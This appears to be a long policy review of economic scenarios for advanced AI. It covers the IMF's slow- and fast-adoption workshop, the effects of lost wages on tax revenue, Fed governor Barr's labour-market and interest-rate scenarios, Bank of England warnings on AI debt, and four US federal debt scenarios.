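In December 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which reviews its members' economic policies and lends to those in difficulty, held an event to consider what would happen if AI became very capable and people adopted it either slowly or fast. The British and World Economic Forum scenarios do not include the slow case. The IMF organised the event with Anton Korinek's research initiative at the University of Virginia, and the Windfall Trust helped write the scenarios. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), published in April, presents the participants' conclusions.

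### One technology, two speeds

Both scenarios cover five years and assume that AI reaches the level of human experts within that time. They also assume that by the early 2030s it can do most cognitive and physical work, partly through robots. This timetable came from the heads of leading AI companies and is much faster than the typical economic forecast. The organisers chose it to prepare for extreme events.

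On the slow path, many countries regulate AI strictly and protect existing jobs. Licensing rules require costly human supervision of AI services, and safety rules limit the use of robots in mines, in factories and on building sites. In 2027, early returns disappoint investors, and firms that borrowed to build data centres get into financial trouble. On the fast path, there are few rules, AI agents help spread the technology, robots build more robots, and some firms have no employees.

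The IMF confusingly calls the slow path "baseline diffusion". It is a scenario, like the fast path, and Barhoumi and colleagues stress that planners can't treat any single AI future as the baseline.

Fixing AI's capability keeps participants from spending the day arguing about when AGI will arrive. It also shows how much depends on adoption. If AI can do 80 percent of all tasks, raising its use from 10 to 60 percent of those tasks increases its share of all tasks from 8 to 48 percent, a wider range than Anthropic's three scenarios cover. Because capability is fixed, the exercise can't help a government plan for AI that stops improving.

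The two paths differ in more than adoption, because only the slow one includes strict regulation and a financial shock in 2027. That shock is hard to reconcile with expert-level AI by about 2030, which presumably needs many new data centres that a financing crisis would make harder to build.

Participants discussed their scenario in two sessions. In "Status Quo", they assumed that governments changed nothing, which tests whether today's taxes and benefits would be adequate. In "Governments Respond", they added the policies they thought likely or important. The resulting list mixes predictions with recommendations, and readers can't always tell which a given policy is.

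### What participants expected without new policies

| | Slow adoption | Fast adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Higher, but lightly regulated industries gain much more than others | Higher still, with more investment |
| Jobs | Older workers are safer, young workers are at more risk, and discouraged people leave the labour force | Widespread losses in routine office and manual work |
| Migration | Displaced workers may move to countries where people still do their kind of work | Rich countries need fewer migrants and have more reason to keep them out |
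| Finance | Disappointed investors stop believing in AI firms' forecasts | Households that lose their income default on loans, which weakens banks |
| Capital flows | Labour laws, energy rules and attitudes to AI affect where firms invest | Firms move quickly to countries with favourable taxes, clear rules, reliable energy and data |

Some of these results were already in the participants' instructions, which described the fast path as one where AI displaces many jobs and a few large firms dominate the technology. The instructions also included the financial shock on the slow path. The participants' reasoning about age, migration and taxes is more informative.

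Participants thought licences, unions and political influence would protect older workers on the slow path. American payroll records show a similar age gap, but those protections probably don't explain it. Programmers, for example, don't need a licence and few belong to unions, so experience may matter more. Participants also thought young people might adapt more easily to new jobs that use AI.

They expected some highly skilled workers whose work complements AI to gain, and owners of capital to gain most. On the first day, Neil Thompson of MIT used his research with David Autor on the expertise a job requires to explain why an occupation's exposure to AI doesn't tell you what will happen to its workers. Satellite navigation took over the hardest part of driving a taxi, so more people could do the job, and pay stagnated or fell. Proofreading software took over an easy part of editing, which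 left fewer jobs but better pay for those who kept them.

The effect on prices was unclear. Automation pushes prices down because firms can produce more and displaced workers buy less, but investment in AI pushes them up. Participants also expected a few suppliers with the most data and computing power to keep competitors out, and cities with good infrastructure to pull further ahead of other regions.

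The evidence for these findings is thin. Barhoumi and colleagues report around 50 participants in one place and about 30 IMF staff and 15 outsiders in another. The participants split into six groups of seven or eight, which had to cover two scenarios and six topics. A conclusion about migration in the fast-adoption scenario may therefore come from a single conversation, and differences between the scenarios may partly reflect differences between the people who discussed them.

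The outside participants came from institutions such as the US Federal Reserve, Google DeepMind, RAND and MIT. The list of institutions includes no finance ministry, trade union or developing country's government, although IMF staff come from many countries. The Chatham House Rule barred participants from revealing who said what, so, as with the Washington workshop, readers can't match views to employers. The published conclusions give no probabilities, vote counts or amounts.

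### How lost wages reach the budget

The exercise adds most to the other scenario sets in its treatment of taxes. When firms employ fewer people or pay them less, total wages fall, and so does revenue from income tax and social insurance contributions. Profits rise, but governments often struggle to tax them because companies can move investment and profits to countries with lower rates. At the same time, more people claim benefits, many of which are funded by the same falling contributions.

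In an invented example, a country has a national income of 100 units and taxes wages at 30 percent and profits at 15 percent. AI cuts wages by 10 units and raises output by 5. Firms pay 4 units for AI services, and the supplier keeps this money as profit.

| | Before AI | AI supplied at home | AI bought from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Profits earned at home | 40 | 55 | 51 |
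| National income | 100 | 105 | 101 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| Tax on profits | 6 | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 23.3 | 22.7 |

Revenue falls even though the country is richer. With AI supplied at home, national income would have to grow by 10 percent instead of 5 to bring revenue back to 24. In the country that imports AI, the revenue loss is nearly twice as large because the supplier's profit is taxable abroad.

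Benefits could cost much more than the lost revenue. If all the lost wages came from job losses and benefits replaced half of those wages, the government would pay out another 5 units. If people instead kept their jobs at lower pay, as with the taxi drivers, most of that cost would disappear. A finance ministry therefore needs to know whether AI is cutting jobs or pay, as well as what is happening to the labour share.

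Where benefits are tied to employment, the budget could also look healthier than the example suggests, because many people who need help wouldn't be entitled to it. Unemployment insurance often runs out after a fixed period and requires a work history, so a graduate who never got a first job may receive nothing.

Governments could face higher interest bills before AI produces any extra growth. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save now, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise. If a government owes a full year's national income and its borrowing rate rises by two percentage points, it will eventually pay another 2 percent of national income in interest each year. Barhoumi and colleagues note that there was little sign in real interest rates that markets expected extremely rapid growth.

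### Proposed benefits, taxes and financial rules

Participants wanted safety nets that don't depend on having had a job and that can expand quickly. They saw universal basic income as an option for the more extreme cases. Retraining and job-search help would still be useful, but some participants warned that retraining is less reliable when the occupations people train for are shrinking too. Complicated applications and stigma can keep people from claiming help they are entitled to.

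Participants preferred taxing rents, meaning profits above what a firm needs to make an investment worthwhile. If investors would build a data centre for an 8 percent return and it earns 20 percent, the government can tax part of the other 12 points and they will still build it. A tax on each robot would also apply to machines that barely pay for themselves, so firms would buy fewer of them. Participants advised against such "blunt 'robot taxes'". They favoured higher taxes on individuals' capital income, with rules against avoidance, and using AI to improve tax enforcement.

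In October 2026, the IMF's managing director similarly recommended tax systems that neither favour nor impede automation excessively (Georgieva, 2026, *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*). By that reasoning, Representative Casar's proposed tax on tokens looks like a poor choice, since it would apply to every use of AI, including uses that make little profit.

Raising taxes on capital is harder if other countries undercut the rate. The IMF's October 2026 *World Economic Outlook* has a chapter on how changes in one country's corporate tax affect others. The workshop participants proposed international cooperation on tax, but they didn't work out an agreement or explain why low-tax countries would join it.

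Participants also wanted regulators to collect better data on who has lent to AI firms, limit risky borrowing, and check whether banks and large investment funds could survive a fall in the value of AI assets. Central banks might have to consider emergency loans to some investment funds as well as banks. That could encourage the funds to take more risks, so participants wanted stricter supervision in return.

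This advice has become more urgent. Georgieva reports that the largest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, rose from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. These companies also invest in AI developers, which then buy computing from them, so a disappointment at one firm could quickly hurt the others.

Many of the proposals resemble those from the Partnership on AI's July workshop in Washington, but the resemblance is weak confirmation because the Windfall Trust helped design both events and the Partnership on AI took part in the IMF's.

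### Countries that buy AI from abroad

Participants expected AI to raise growth in poorer countries, but by less than in rich ones, and by the most in the United States. Georgieva reports that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with 40 percent worldwide. Lower exposure should mean that fewer people in poor countries lose work to AI used in their own country, but it also means that firms there have fewer uses for AI. Advanced economies also have three times better digital infrastructure than low-income countries.

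A poor country can lose jobs to AI without adopting it. If robots make it cheap to sew shirts in Europe, a garment factory in Asia may close. Strict rules or job protection at home wouldn't prevent this, because the adoption happens elsewhere. Rich countries may also want fewer migrants just as those factories close. Migrants would then send less money home, an effect that Barhoumi and colleagues don't discuss.

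The tax problem is also worst in countries that buy AI services rather than produce them. A tax on excess profits raises little revenue for a government if the companies earning them are abroad. The government could instead tax its own firms' purchases of AI. That tax would be much easier to collect, but it would make AI more expensive for the businesses the government wants to modernise. Such a government might reasonably accept a tax on AI use that the IMF would advise the United States against.

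Participants suggested that governments give small firms access to shared computing facilities or publicly funded AI models. Poor countries could afford less of this, and many already have large debts. For sub-Saharan Africa, Georgieva recommends attracting private money with targeted subsidies and guarantees. Guarantees cost little at first, but the government has to pay if a guaranteed project fails.

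Nobody has measured these effects well. Kose and Stamm (2026) point out in the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* that most studies of AI and growth cover the United States and other advanced economies. They add that systems trained on English-language data may need a lot of adapting before they are useful elsewhere. The IMF's own model of the gap between countries, from *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), accounts for how prepared each country is. But Barhoumi and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't explicitly include the institutional and organisational obstacles that slow adoption on the slow path.

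Growth did become more concentrated in 2026. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that 32 countries accounted for 95 percent of global growth in the IMF's October outlook, down from 54 in April. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that energy importers with little connection to the AI industry, including many low-income countries, face the hardest conditions. This isn't yet evidence for the workshop's predictions, because the concentration came from a war that raised energy prices and a boom in AI hardware, not from firms replacing workers.

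### AI scenarios in the IMF's forecasts

The IMF has since quantified AI scenarios, but mostly for investment and markets. In its January 2026 forecast, it estimated that wider adoption could add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to global growth in the medium term, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. A market correction could instead cut growth by about 0.4 points, according to eWeek's *AI Is Quietly Propping Up the Global Economy, IMF Says*. In April, the same month as the workshop's conclusions, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* included scenarios for a longer or wider war in the Middle East.

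AI scenarios returned in October. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes three:

- **Productivity boom:** widespread use of AI brings strong growth with inflation under control.
- **Supply bottlenecks:** AI works as hoped, but chipmakers and others can't keep up with demand. Inflation and interest rates rise and growth suffers at first, though the productivity gains arrive later.
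- **Bust:** AI or its profits disappoint, and investors lose confidence. US investment, Asian exports, share prices and the dollar all fall.

The bust lowers global growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. Growth could fall to about 2.1 percent if it would otherwise have matched the 3.4 percent forecast for 2027. The IMF calls this a scenario rather than a forecast and doesn't say which of its three scenarios is most likely. The reduction is about three times as large as the one in January's scenario, but the two may not be comparable because they may assume crashes of different sizes.

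The October scenarios only partly match the workshop's two paths. The bust resembles the slow path's financial shock in 2027, and the boom has some of the fast path's growth. As reported, none of the three October scenarios is built around mass displacement of workers or a shrinking labour share. A finance minister can use them to estimate the damage from a crash, but not what would happen to income tax revenue if AI succeeded and employers needed far fewer people.

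Georgieva herself estimates that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth over the next decade, making the world economy roughly 5 percent larger. That is a small gain if AI can do most cognitive and physical work by the early 2030s, as the workshop assumed. But economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues also expected a small gain, only about one extra percentage point of annual US growth even with rapid AI progress.

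Her statements about jobs that week are harder to reconcile. At an event in Bangkok she called AI's effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami" and said some of it was already visible, Kurtenbach reports. Three days later she wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far. Both could be true if she first meant changes in hiring and then total employment. IMF research on Asia and the Pacific found that employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10 percent in occupations highly exposed to AI.

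She later said the net effect on jobs is positive, partly because people who profit from the boom spend more on services. But those service jobs often pay badly, and she gave the example of young people serving coffee instead of starting professional careers, according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*. A government could then collect less income tax even if unemployment did not rise.

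Barhoumi and colleagues recommended that budget analysis include scenarios in which labour's share of income keeps falling, and that the IMF update its AI scenarios regularly. Georgieva has asked governments to re-examine their medium-term budgets because AI could erode the tax base. The IMF's web page *Artificial Intelligence* also lists bringing AI into surveillance, the IMF's regular reviews of its members' economies. Those reviews would be a good place to estimate how much revenue a country could lose, especially one with no AI industry of its own to tax.

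## The Federal Reserve's labour-market scenarios and interest-rate policy

Participants in the IMF's workshop couldn't say whether AI would push prices up or down. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, needs a working answer because it sets short-term interest rates to keep employment as high as possible and inflation near 2 percent. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, has used scenarios in two speeches to work out what AI could mean for jobs and interest rates, speaking for himself rather than for the Fed. Barr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, described two scenarios, citing Korinek and Suh's paper. Nine months later, Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, described three.

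### Two scenarios, then three

| Scenario | Assumptions | Jobs | Productivity and pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental progress (2025) | Firms adopt AI briskly, or AI advances quickly and then levels off | Most occupations survive in a changed form; participation stays high and could rise | Widespread gains raise real wages |
| Transformation (2025) | AI takes over a broad range of office and manual jobs | Employment could fall, or the economy could find new work for most people | Growth is fast, but the labour share could drop steeply |
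| Gradual adoption (2026) | AI spreads like earlier major technologies, perhaps a bit faster | Unemployment may rise for a while; many workers retrain | Productivity grows at least as fast as around 2000, and real wages rise |
| Jobless boom (2026) | AI improves exponentially and firms adopt it extremely fast | Layoffs soar, and later many people leave the labour force | Growth is unprecedented, but a small group could take most of the gains |
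| Stalled progress (2026) | Training data, electricity or capital runs short, or investment collapses | The main risk moves from jobs to finance | A modest boost fades over time |

Barr's scenarios changed most in how they treat stalled AI progress. In 2025, a plateau was one version of the incremental scenario, and fairly benign because workers had time to adjust. By February 2026, he was citing an estimate that AI investment would require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. If AI stalls after companies have borrowed that much, lenders could suffer losses. He compared this with the American railways of the 1890s, whose bankruptcies weakened the banks that had lent to them. Stalled progress probably became a separate scenario because borrowing had grown.

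In 2025, Barr said that under rapid change it was difficult to know how many jobs would exist. His 2026 scenario is also bleaker here, with a large share of the population "essentially unemployable". He doesn't expect this to happen, and his base case is a painful but fairly short disruption, after which new jobs appear and real wages rise.

### The signs Barr looks for

In 2025, Barr listed four things to watch: how businesses use AI, how well it performs against people in tests, what jobs and skills employers advertise for, and which occupations and industries are growing. He expected job advertisements to change before employment did. But he gave no thresholds for telling the two scenarios apart, and the data were poor. Survey estimates of the share of firms using AI ranged from 5 to 40 percent at the time.

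By 2026, Barr thought the research fitted the gradual-adoption scenario best. Total employment had hardly changed, although young workers in exposed occupations were falling behind. In a New York Fed survey, far more of the firms using AI planned to retrain staff than to lay them off. About 30 percent of US businesses with more than 250 employees used AI in December 2025. Barr accepted that this evidence didn't rule out the more extreme scenarios.

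For the scenario in which AI progress stalls, he pointed to a warning sign in company accounts. Firms used to spread the cost of computer chips over three years, but some now use five or more for AI chips. Over five years, a $30,000 chip reduces reported profit by $6,000 a year instead of $10,000. If the chip is obsolete after three years, the firm has been overstating its profits, and investors may have paid too much for its shares.

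### Why the cause of unemployment matters

Cutting interest rates works well against unemployment if, for example, an insurer has laid off claims clerks because sales are down, but much less well if AI now processes the claims and the only vacancies nearby are for electricians.

Economists use two benchmarks to judge how high interest rates should be:

- **The natural rate of unemployment (u\*)** is the unemployment rate when employment is as high as it can stay without causing undesirably high inflation.
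- **The neutral interest rate (r\*)** is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, at which the economy runs at its full potential and inflation stays at 2 percent.

Nobody can observe either of them directly, and AI could move both. Rapid adoption would probably raise the natural rate of unemployment, because displaced workers would spend longer retraining and looking for jobs in new occupations. Barr noted in 2025 that the rate could instead fall if AI shifted the workforce towards groups with low unemployment, such as graduates. That seems less likely if AI mainly automates graduates' work, a possibility he discussed in 2026.

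Barr expects the neutral rate to rise if AI makes productivity grow faster for a long time, because firms would want to borrow more to invest and households would save less in expectation of higher pay. The effect on household saving fits gradual adoption better than a jobless boom, in which people who expect to lose their jobs would have reason to save more, as would the owners of capital who would receive most of the gains. The neutral rate would then rise only if investment demand outweighed this extra saving. Barr also points out that AI might only keep productivity growth near its usual rate as the effects of older inventions fade, in which case it might not raise the neutral rate above today's level.

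### The same rise in unemployment, four decisions

A simple version of a rule devised by the economist John Taylor shows how much the cause matters. The Fed doesn't follow it mechanically.

Policy rate = r\* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) − (unemployment − u\*)

Suppose unemployment is at its natural rate of 4 percent, inflation is 2 percent and the neutral interest rate is 1 percent. The rule gives a policy rate of 3 percent. Unemployment then rises to 6 percent while inflation stays the same.

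| Why unemployment rose | Natural rate | Neutral rate | Policy rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending fell after an AI bust | 4% | 1% | 1% | Cut by 2 points |
| Half weak spending, half unwanted skills | 5% | 1% | 2% | Cut by 1 point |
| Employers no longer want the workers' skills | 6% | 1% | 3% | Hold |
| Unwanted skills, plus an investment boom | 6% | 2% | 4% | Raise by 1 point |

Citrini Research's crash would belong mostly in the first row. If the Fed mistook the situation in the last row for that kind of slump, it would set rates three percentage points too low, causing inflation without restoring the claims clerks' jobs. If it made the opposite mistake, it would set rates too high and keep people out of work who would otherwise have been hired.

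Barr warns that the two kinds of unemployment are hard to tell apart as they happen. Vacancies usually help, because they fall almost everywhere in a slump, whereas some employers keep advertising and raise pay if workers have the wrong skills. But a jobless boom might also produce few vacancies, so it could easily look like a slump. The rule above would also ignore anyone who had stopped looking for work.

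The interest rate also depends on how AI affects inflation. In the last row, the rule gives a rate of 2.5 percent if inflation falls to 1 percent and 5.5 percent if it rises to 3 percent. Fed officials debated for much of 2026 which outcome was more likely.

### The disagreement inside the Fed

Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chairman in May 2026, had argued in a newspaper article in late 2025 that AI would be a "significant disinflationary force". If firms can produce more at lower cost, the economy can grow faster without inflation, and the Fed might be able to cut rates. But Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, said in May 2026 that it would be risky to count on future productivity to solve today's inflation problem, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026).

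Barr had already concluded in February that the AI boom was unlikely to be a reason for lower rates. He expected a higher neutral rate and thought data centres could push up prices in the short term if the power grid couldn't meet their demand. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson similarly said in November that permanently faster productivity growth could raise interest rates even if inflation fell. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*, reports that several other policymakers were worried about inflation from AI construction, which had raised demand for chips, electricity and copper. Smartphone prices had just risen at the fastest pace on record.

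Part of this dispute is about timing. Data centres need copper and electricity while companies build them, and most of the productivity gains will come later, if at all. Warsh could therefore be right about the 2030s and still be wrong to cut rates in 2026. For now the critics have the stronger case, because the price rises are already visible.

Warsh gave more attention to the risks in a speech on 16 November, though he didn't mention inflation. He described three possibilities, which Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) says he presented as illustrations and not forecasts:

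- Productivity rises, workers and owners of capital share the gains, and the economy stays close to full employment.
- Growth is above its long-run average, but automation pushes unemployment above the level consistent with full employment.
- Returns on AI investment disappoint, share prices fall, and the economy slows.

These are close to Barr's three scenarios, but the second is much milder than a jobless boom. It also counts the extra unemployment as above the full-employment level, so the rule above calls for lower rates. Barr is concerned that the full-employment level of unemployment could itself rise, in which case lower rates would mostly produce inflation.

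Kevin Warsh said Fed staff have begun to evaluate AI scenarios. Pringle (2026) reports in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* that the scenarios range from a growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure.

Warsh has also set up a task force on productivity and jobs. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) lists its outside leaders as the investor Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic who helped write that company's three scenarios. The Office of Senator Warnock's *Letter to Chair Warsh on the Task Force on Productivity and Jobs* (2026) objects that all three have direct financial ties to the AI industry. The objection is reasonable, even though Jones's own work stresses how bottlenecks could delay the gains from AI. Warsh could easily have addressed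 it by appointing a fourth leader without such ties.

### Whether scenarios have changed interest rates

The officials' public statements don't tie any interest-rate decision to an AI scenario. In August, Warsh said in *In Our Time* (2026) that the task forces' recommendations would "have no bearing on decisions we make in the current policy conjuncture". In February, Barr argued for keeping rates steady because of inflation, partly from tariffs, and a stable job market.

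In 2025, Barr modestly raised his own estimate of the long-run neutral rate because productivity was growing faster. This is the closest thing to an effect on interest-rate policy, but he attributed the growth mainly to labour-saving investment after the pandemic and to new businesses, and said generative AI had played a limited part so far.

AI affects the debate over interest rates through prices that have already risen. In November, many members of the rate-setting committee signalled support for further rate increases after inflation picked up, and several attributed some of the inflation to data centres. They were reacting to current data rather than to a scenario for 2030.

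### Borrowing for AI and the Bank of England's warning

Interest rates are a poor tool against the financial damage in Barr's third scenario. Lower rates can support spending after a crash, but to keep lending, banks also need enough capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses).

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It concludes that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount and about 8 percent of all bonds from financially strong companies.

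Bonds are only part of what AI companies owe. In a November speech, Barr said their off-balance-sheet obligations exceeded $3 trillion and had grown faster than their recorded debt (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026). These obligations include signed leases on unfinished data centres. Investors may not know who would bear the losses if a data centre turned out to be worth less than expected. In a survey for the Fed's November stability report, 87 percent of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system (Reuters, *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

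A central bank could test for this by assuming a fall in AI-related share and bond prices and calculating each bank's losses. Suppose a British bank has £14 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-adjusted assets. If the fall costs it £3 billion, its capital drops to £11 billion, or about 11 percent of those assets. The £3 billion loss is hard to estimate because the bank may also have lent to investment funds that hold AI bonds, or to suppliers that depend on data-centre orders.

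Warsh's remark about staff scenarios is the clearest sign of a central bank working on such a test, since one of his examples was a fall in share prices. Press accounts of the speech give neither the size of the fall nor an estimate of bank losses. The IMF has estimated the effect of an AI bust on economic growth, but not on individual banks.

The Bank of England has moved to loosen capital requirements for banks even as its warnings about AI have grown stronger. In December 2025, it warned of a possible sharp correction in technology shares and announced plans to lower the capital that banks must hold, to encourage lending, according to BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. In November 2026, it issued a stronger warning about AI debt alongside measures to reduce capital requirements, which could let banks lend another £175 billion, according to Radar Digital's *BoE warns about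 AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026).

These positions are consistent if British banks have little exposure to AI debt, either directly or through the funds they lend to. The Bank's own warning that stress is more likely to spread makes that harder to assume.

Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) reports that the Bank of England kept one protection in place, a separate capital buffer of 2 percent, while listing AI as a risk. For the bank in the example, the buffer is worth £2 billion, or two-thirds of the assumed loss. Regulators can release it in a crisis so that banks keep lending. But the Bank of England hasn't publicly linked the buffer's size to an AI scenario, and it also listed private credit and heavy borrowing by investors as risks.

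## Four AI scenarios for the US federal budget

Higher interest rates also cost the US government money, because it owes about as much as the economy produces in a year. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) present four scenarios for how AI could change that debt over 30 years. The scenarios start from the budget projections that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) makes for Congress and, like most of the sets above, come without probabilities.

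### The baseline

CBO projects what would happen if tax and spending laws stayed broadly the same. In February, CBO (2026) projected that federal debt would rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036. Its longer projection reaches 175 percent in 2056. These projections change a lot from year to year. According to *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*, by the budget pressure group CRFB, the projection for 2055 rose from 156 to 172 percent within a year, mainly because of the 2025 tax law and higher interest rates.

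CBO's baseline assumes that AI adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth over the coming decade. That makes output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would be without AI, Fortune (2026) reports. CBO hasn't published a figure for later years.

The baseline does not include large job losses. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that unemployment will return to 4.2 percent in 2032 and that labour force participation will slip from 62.5 to 61.9 percent because the make-up of the population is changing. CBO (2026) also keeps wages and salaries at about 42 percent of GDP until 2036, so AI doesn't shift income from workers to owners of capital in the baseline.

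Dynan and colleagues add the following effects to that baseline.

| Scenario | Extra TFP growth a year | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO baseline | None | None | Nobody | No change | 175% of GDP |
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to their income | +16% | 136% |
| Gains to the top fifth | 0.5 points | None | Workers and owners in the top fifth of households | +16% | 126% |
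| Job losses with new jobs | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, participation down 1 | As above | +16% | 126% |
| Permanent displacement | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 | Owners of capital in the top fifth | +35% | 126% |

Debt is lower than the baseline in every scenario and higher than today's in every scenario.

### Why faster growth lowers the debt

In the shared-gains scenario, total factor productivity (TFP) in the private non-farm economy grows 1.6 percent a year instead of 1.1. This sector makes up about three-quarters of the economy, so GDP growth rises directly by 0.38 percentage points a year. Firms also invest more, and GDP is 5 percent higher than in the baseline after ten years, 10 percent higher after twenty and 16 percent higher after thirty. Debt is then 39 percentage points of GDP lower than in the baseline.

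Extra tax revenue accounts for only 2 of the 39 points. Tax receipts rise with incomes, but so does GDP, so revenue as a share of GDP is only 0.14 points higher after three decades. It rises slightly because income tax brackets increase no faster than prices, so people whose pay grows faster than prices move into higher brackets. Another 7 of the 39 points come from old debt shrinking relative to a bigger economy, although higher interest rates partly offset this.

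The other 30 points come from benefits and programmes that grow more slowly than GDP:

- **Social Security:** new retirees' pensions follow wages, but after that they follow prices. Someone who retires in 2026 would get the same pension in 2046 as without AI, while workers would earn about 10 percent more.
- **Medicare:** in CBO's method, faster growth has no effect on this health spending for the first ten years.
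- **Medicaid:** as incomes rise, fewer people are poor enough to qualify for this health insurance.
- **Discretionary spending:** Congress sets this every year for defence, research, transport and much else. Dynan and colleagues let it follow prices for ten years and then move towards growing with GDP. By 2056 it is down to 4.5 percent of GDP, compared with 6.1 percent in 2025, though part of that fall is already in the baseline.

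The saving therefore depends on voters and lawmakers accepting a government that is smaller relative to the economy. Past budgets suggest they won't accept the full reduction, since revenue and non-defence discretionary spending have shown no trend relative to GDP for six decades, and defence spending has shown none for three. If Congress kept both revenue and spending at their baseline shares of GDP, only the 7 points of saving from old debt would remain, and debt would reach about 168 percent of GDP.

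That is probably too pessimistic, since Congress would have to change the law to raise the pensions of people who have already retired. Discretionary spending is easier to restore, but it seems to account for only 6 or 7 of the 30 points. Discretionary spending follows prices for ten years, so in an economy that is 5 percent larger, it ends up about 5 percent smaller relative to GDP. That saves roughly a quarter of a percent of GDP a year from then on.

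Interest rates are the other weak point. CBO expects them to rise by about as much as TFP growth does. If they didn't rise at all, debt would be another 12 points lower. But CBO assumed that ten-year government bonds would pay 4.1 percent on average in 2026, and by 24 September they paid 5.2 percent. If rates gradually rose to one point above the baseline, debt would reach 222 percent of GDP in 2056, according to a CBO analysis that the Senate Budget Committee's Democratic staff published in *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026). Those 47 extra points would more than cancel the saving from shared gains.

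AI is already one of the reasons for high interest rates. *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone can steady US debt* (Ma, 2026) lists heavy bond issuance by cloud companies among the causes, along with oil prices, a strong economy and the size of the debt itself. The federal government may therefore be paying more interest because of the AI boom before it benefits much from the growth.

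### Gains that go to the top fifth

If all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of households, debt falls by 49 points instead of 39. These households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. After thirty years the extra income is about 14 percent of GDP, so the higher rate raises about 0.7 percent of GDP more each year. Higher Medicaid spending offsets a little of this revenue, because fewer people's incomes rise enough to make them ineligible.

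A budget office that ranked scenarios by debt would therefore prefer this one to the shared-gains scenario, even though four-fifths of households get nothing from AI except whatever the government gives them.

Congress could respond by returning to the tax rules of the mid-2010s and spending the extra revenue on people outside the top fifth. It could extend health insurance subsidies or housing help to more poor households, or offer everyone cheap or free services such as pre-school education, job training or care for older people. Dynan and colleagues think services for everyone might win wider support and carry less stigma, but they don't recommend either approach. They note that recent Congresses have expanded health coverage but also cut taxes, in 2017 and 2025.

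### Job losses with new jobs

In this scenario, AI displaces one occupation after another, perhaps call-centre staff and then some kinds of lawyer. New jobs appear, but many displaced workers lack the skills for them. By Dynan and colleagues' figures, about 3 million displaced workers, or 2 percent of the labour force, are out of work at any time. By comparison, Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007.

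The figure of 3 million looks too low. It comes from adding one percentage point of unemployment to one percentage point of participation, but unemployment is a share of the labour force, while participation is a share of all adults, a much larger group. One point of participation is about 2.8 million people and one point of unemployment is about 1.7 million, for a total of about 4.5 million. The same correction raises permanent displacement from about 10 million people to about 14 million.

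Dynan and colleagues discuss three kinds of help for people who lose their jobs:

- **Unemployment insurance** generally replaces about half of a worker's wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. It already exists and nobody has to prove that AI caused the layoff. But someone changing occupation may need longer than six months, and longer benefits make people search less urgently.
- **Wage insurance** tops up pay after a worker takes a worse job. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for people who lost work to foreign trade, workers aged 50 and over could get half the difference for up to two years. Someone who went from $60,000 to $40,000 would have received $10,000 a year, subject to the programme's limits. One study found that eligibility substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run.
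- **Training** has a mixed record. Programmes that screen applicants and prepare them for industries that are hiring locally have produced lasting gains. TAA's training raised earnings too, but the effect faded within ten years, perhaps because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted.

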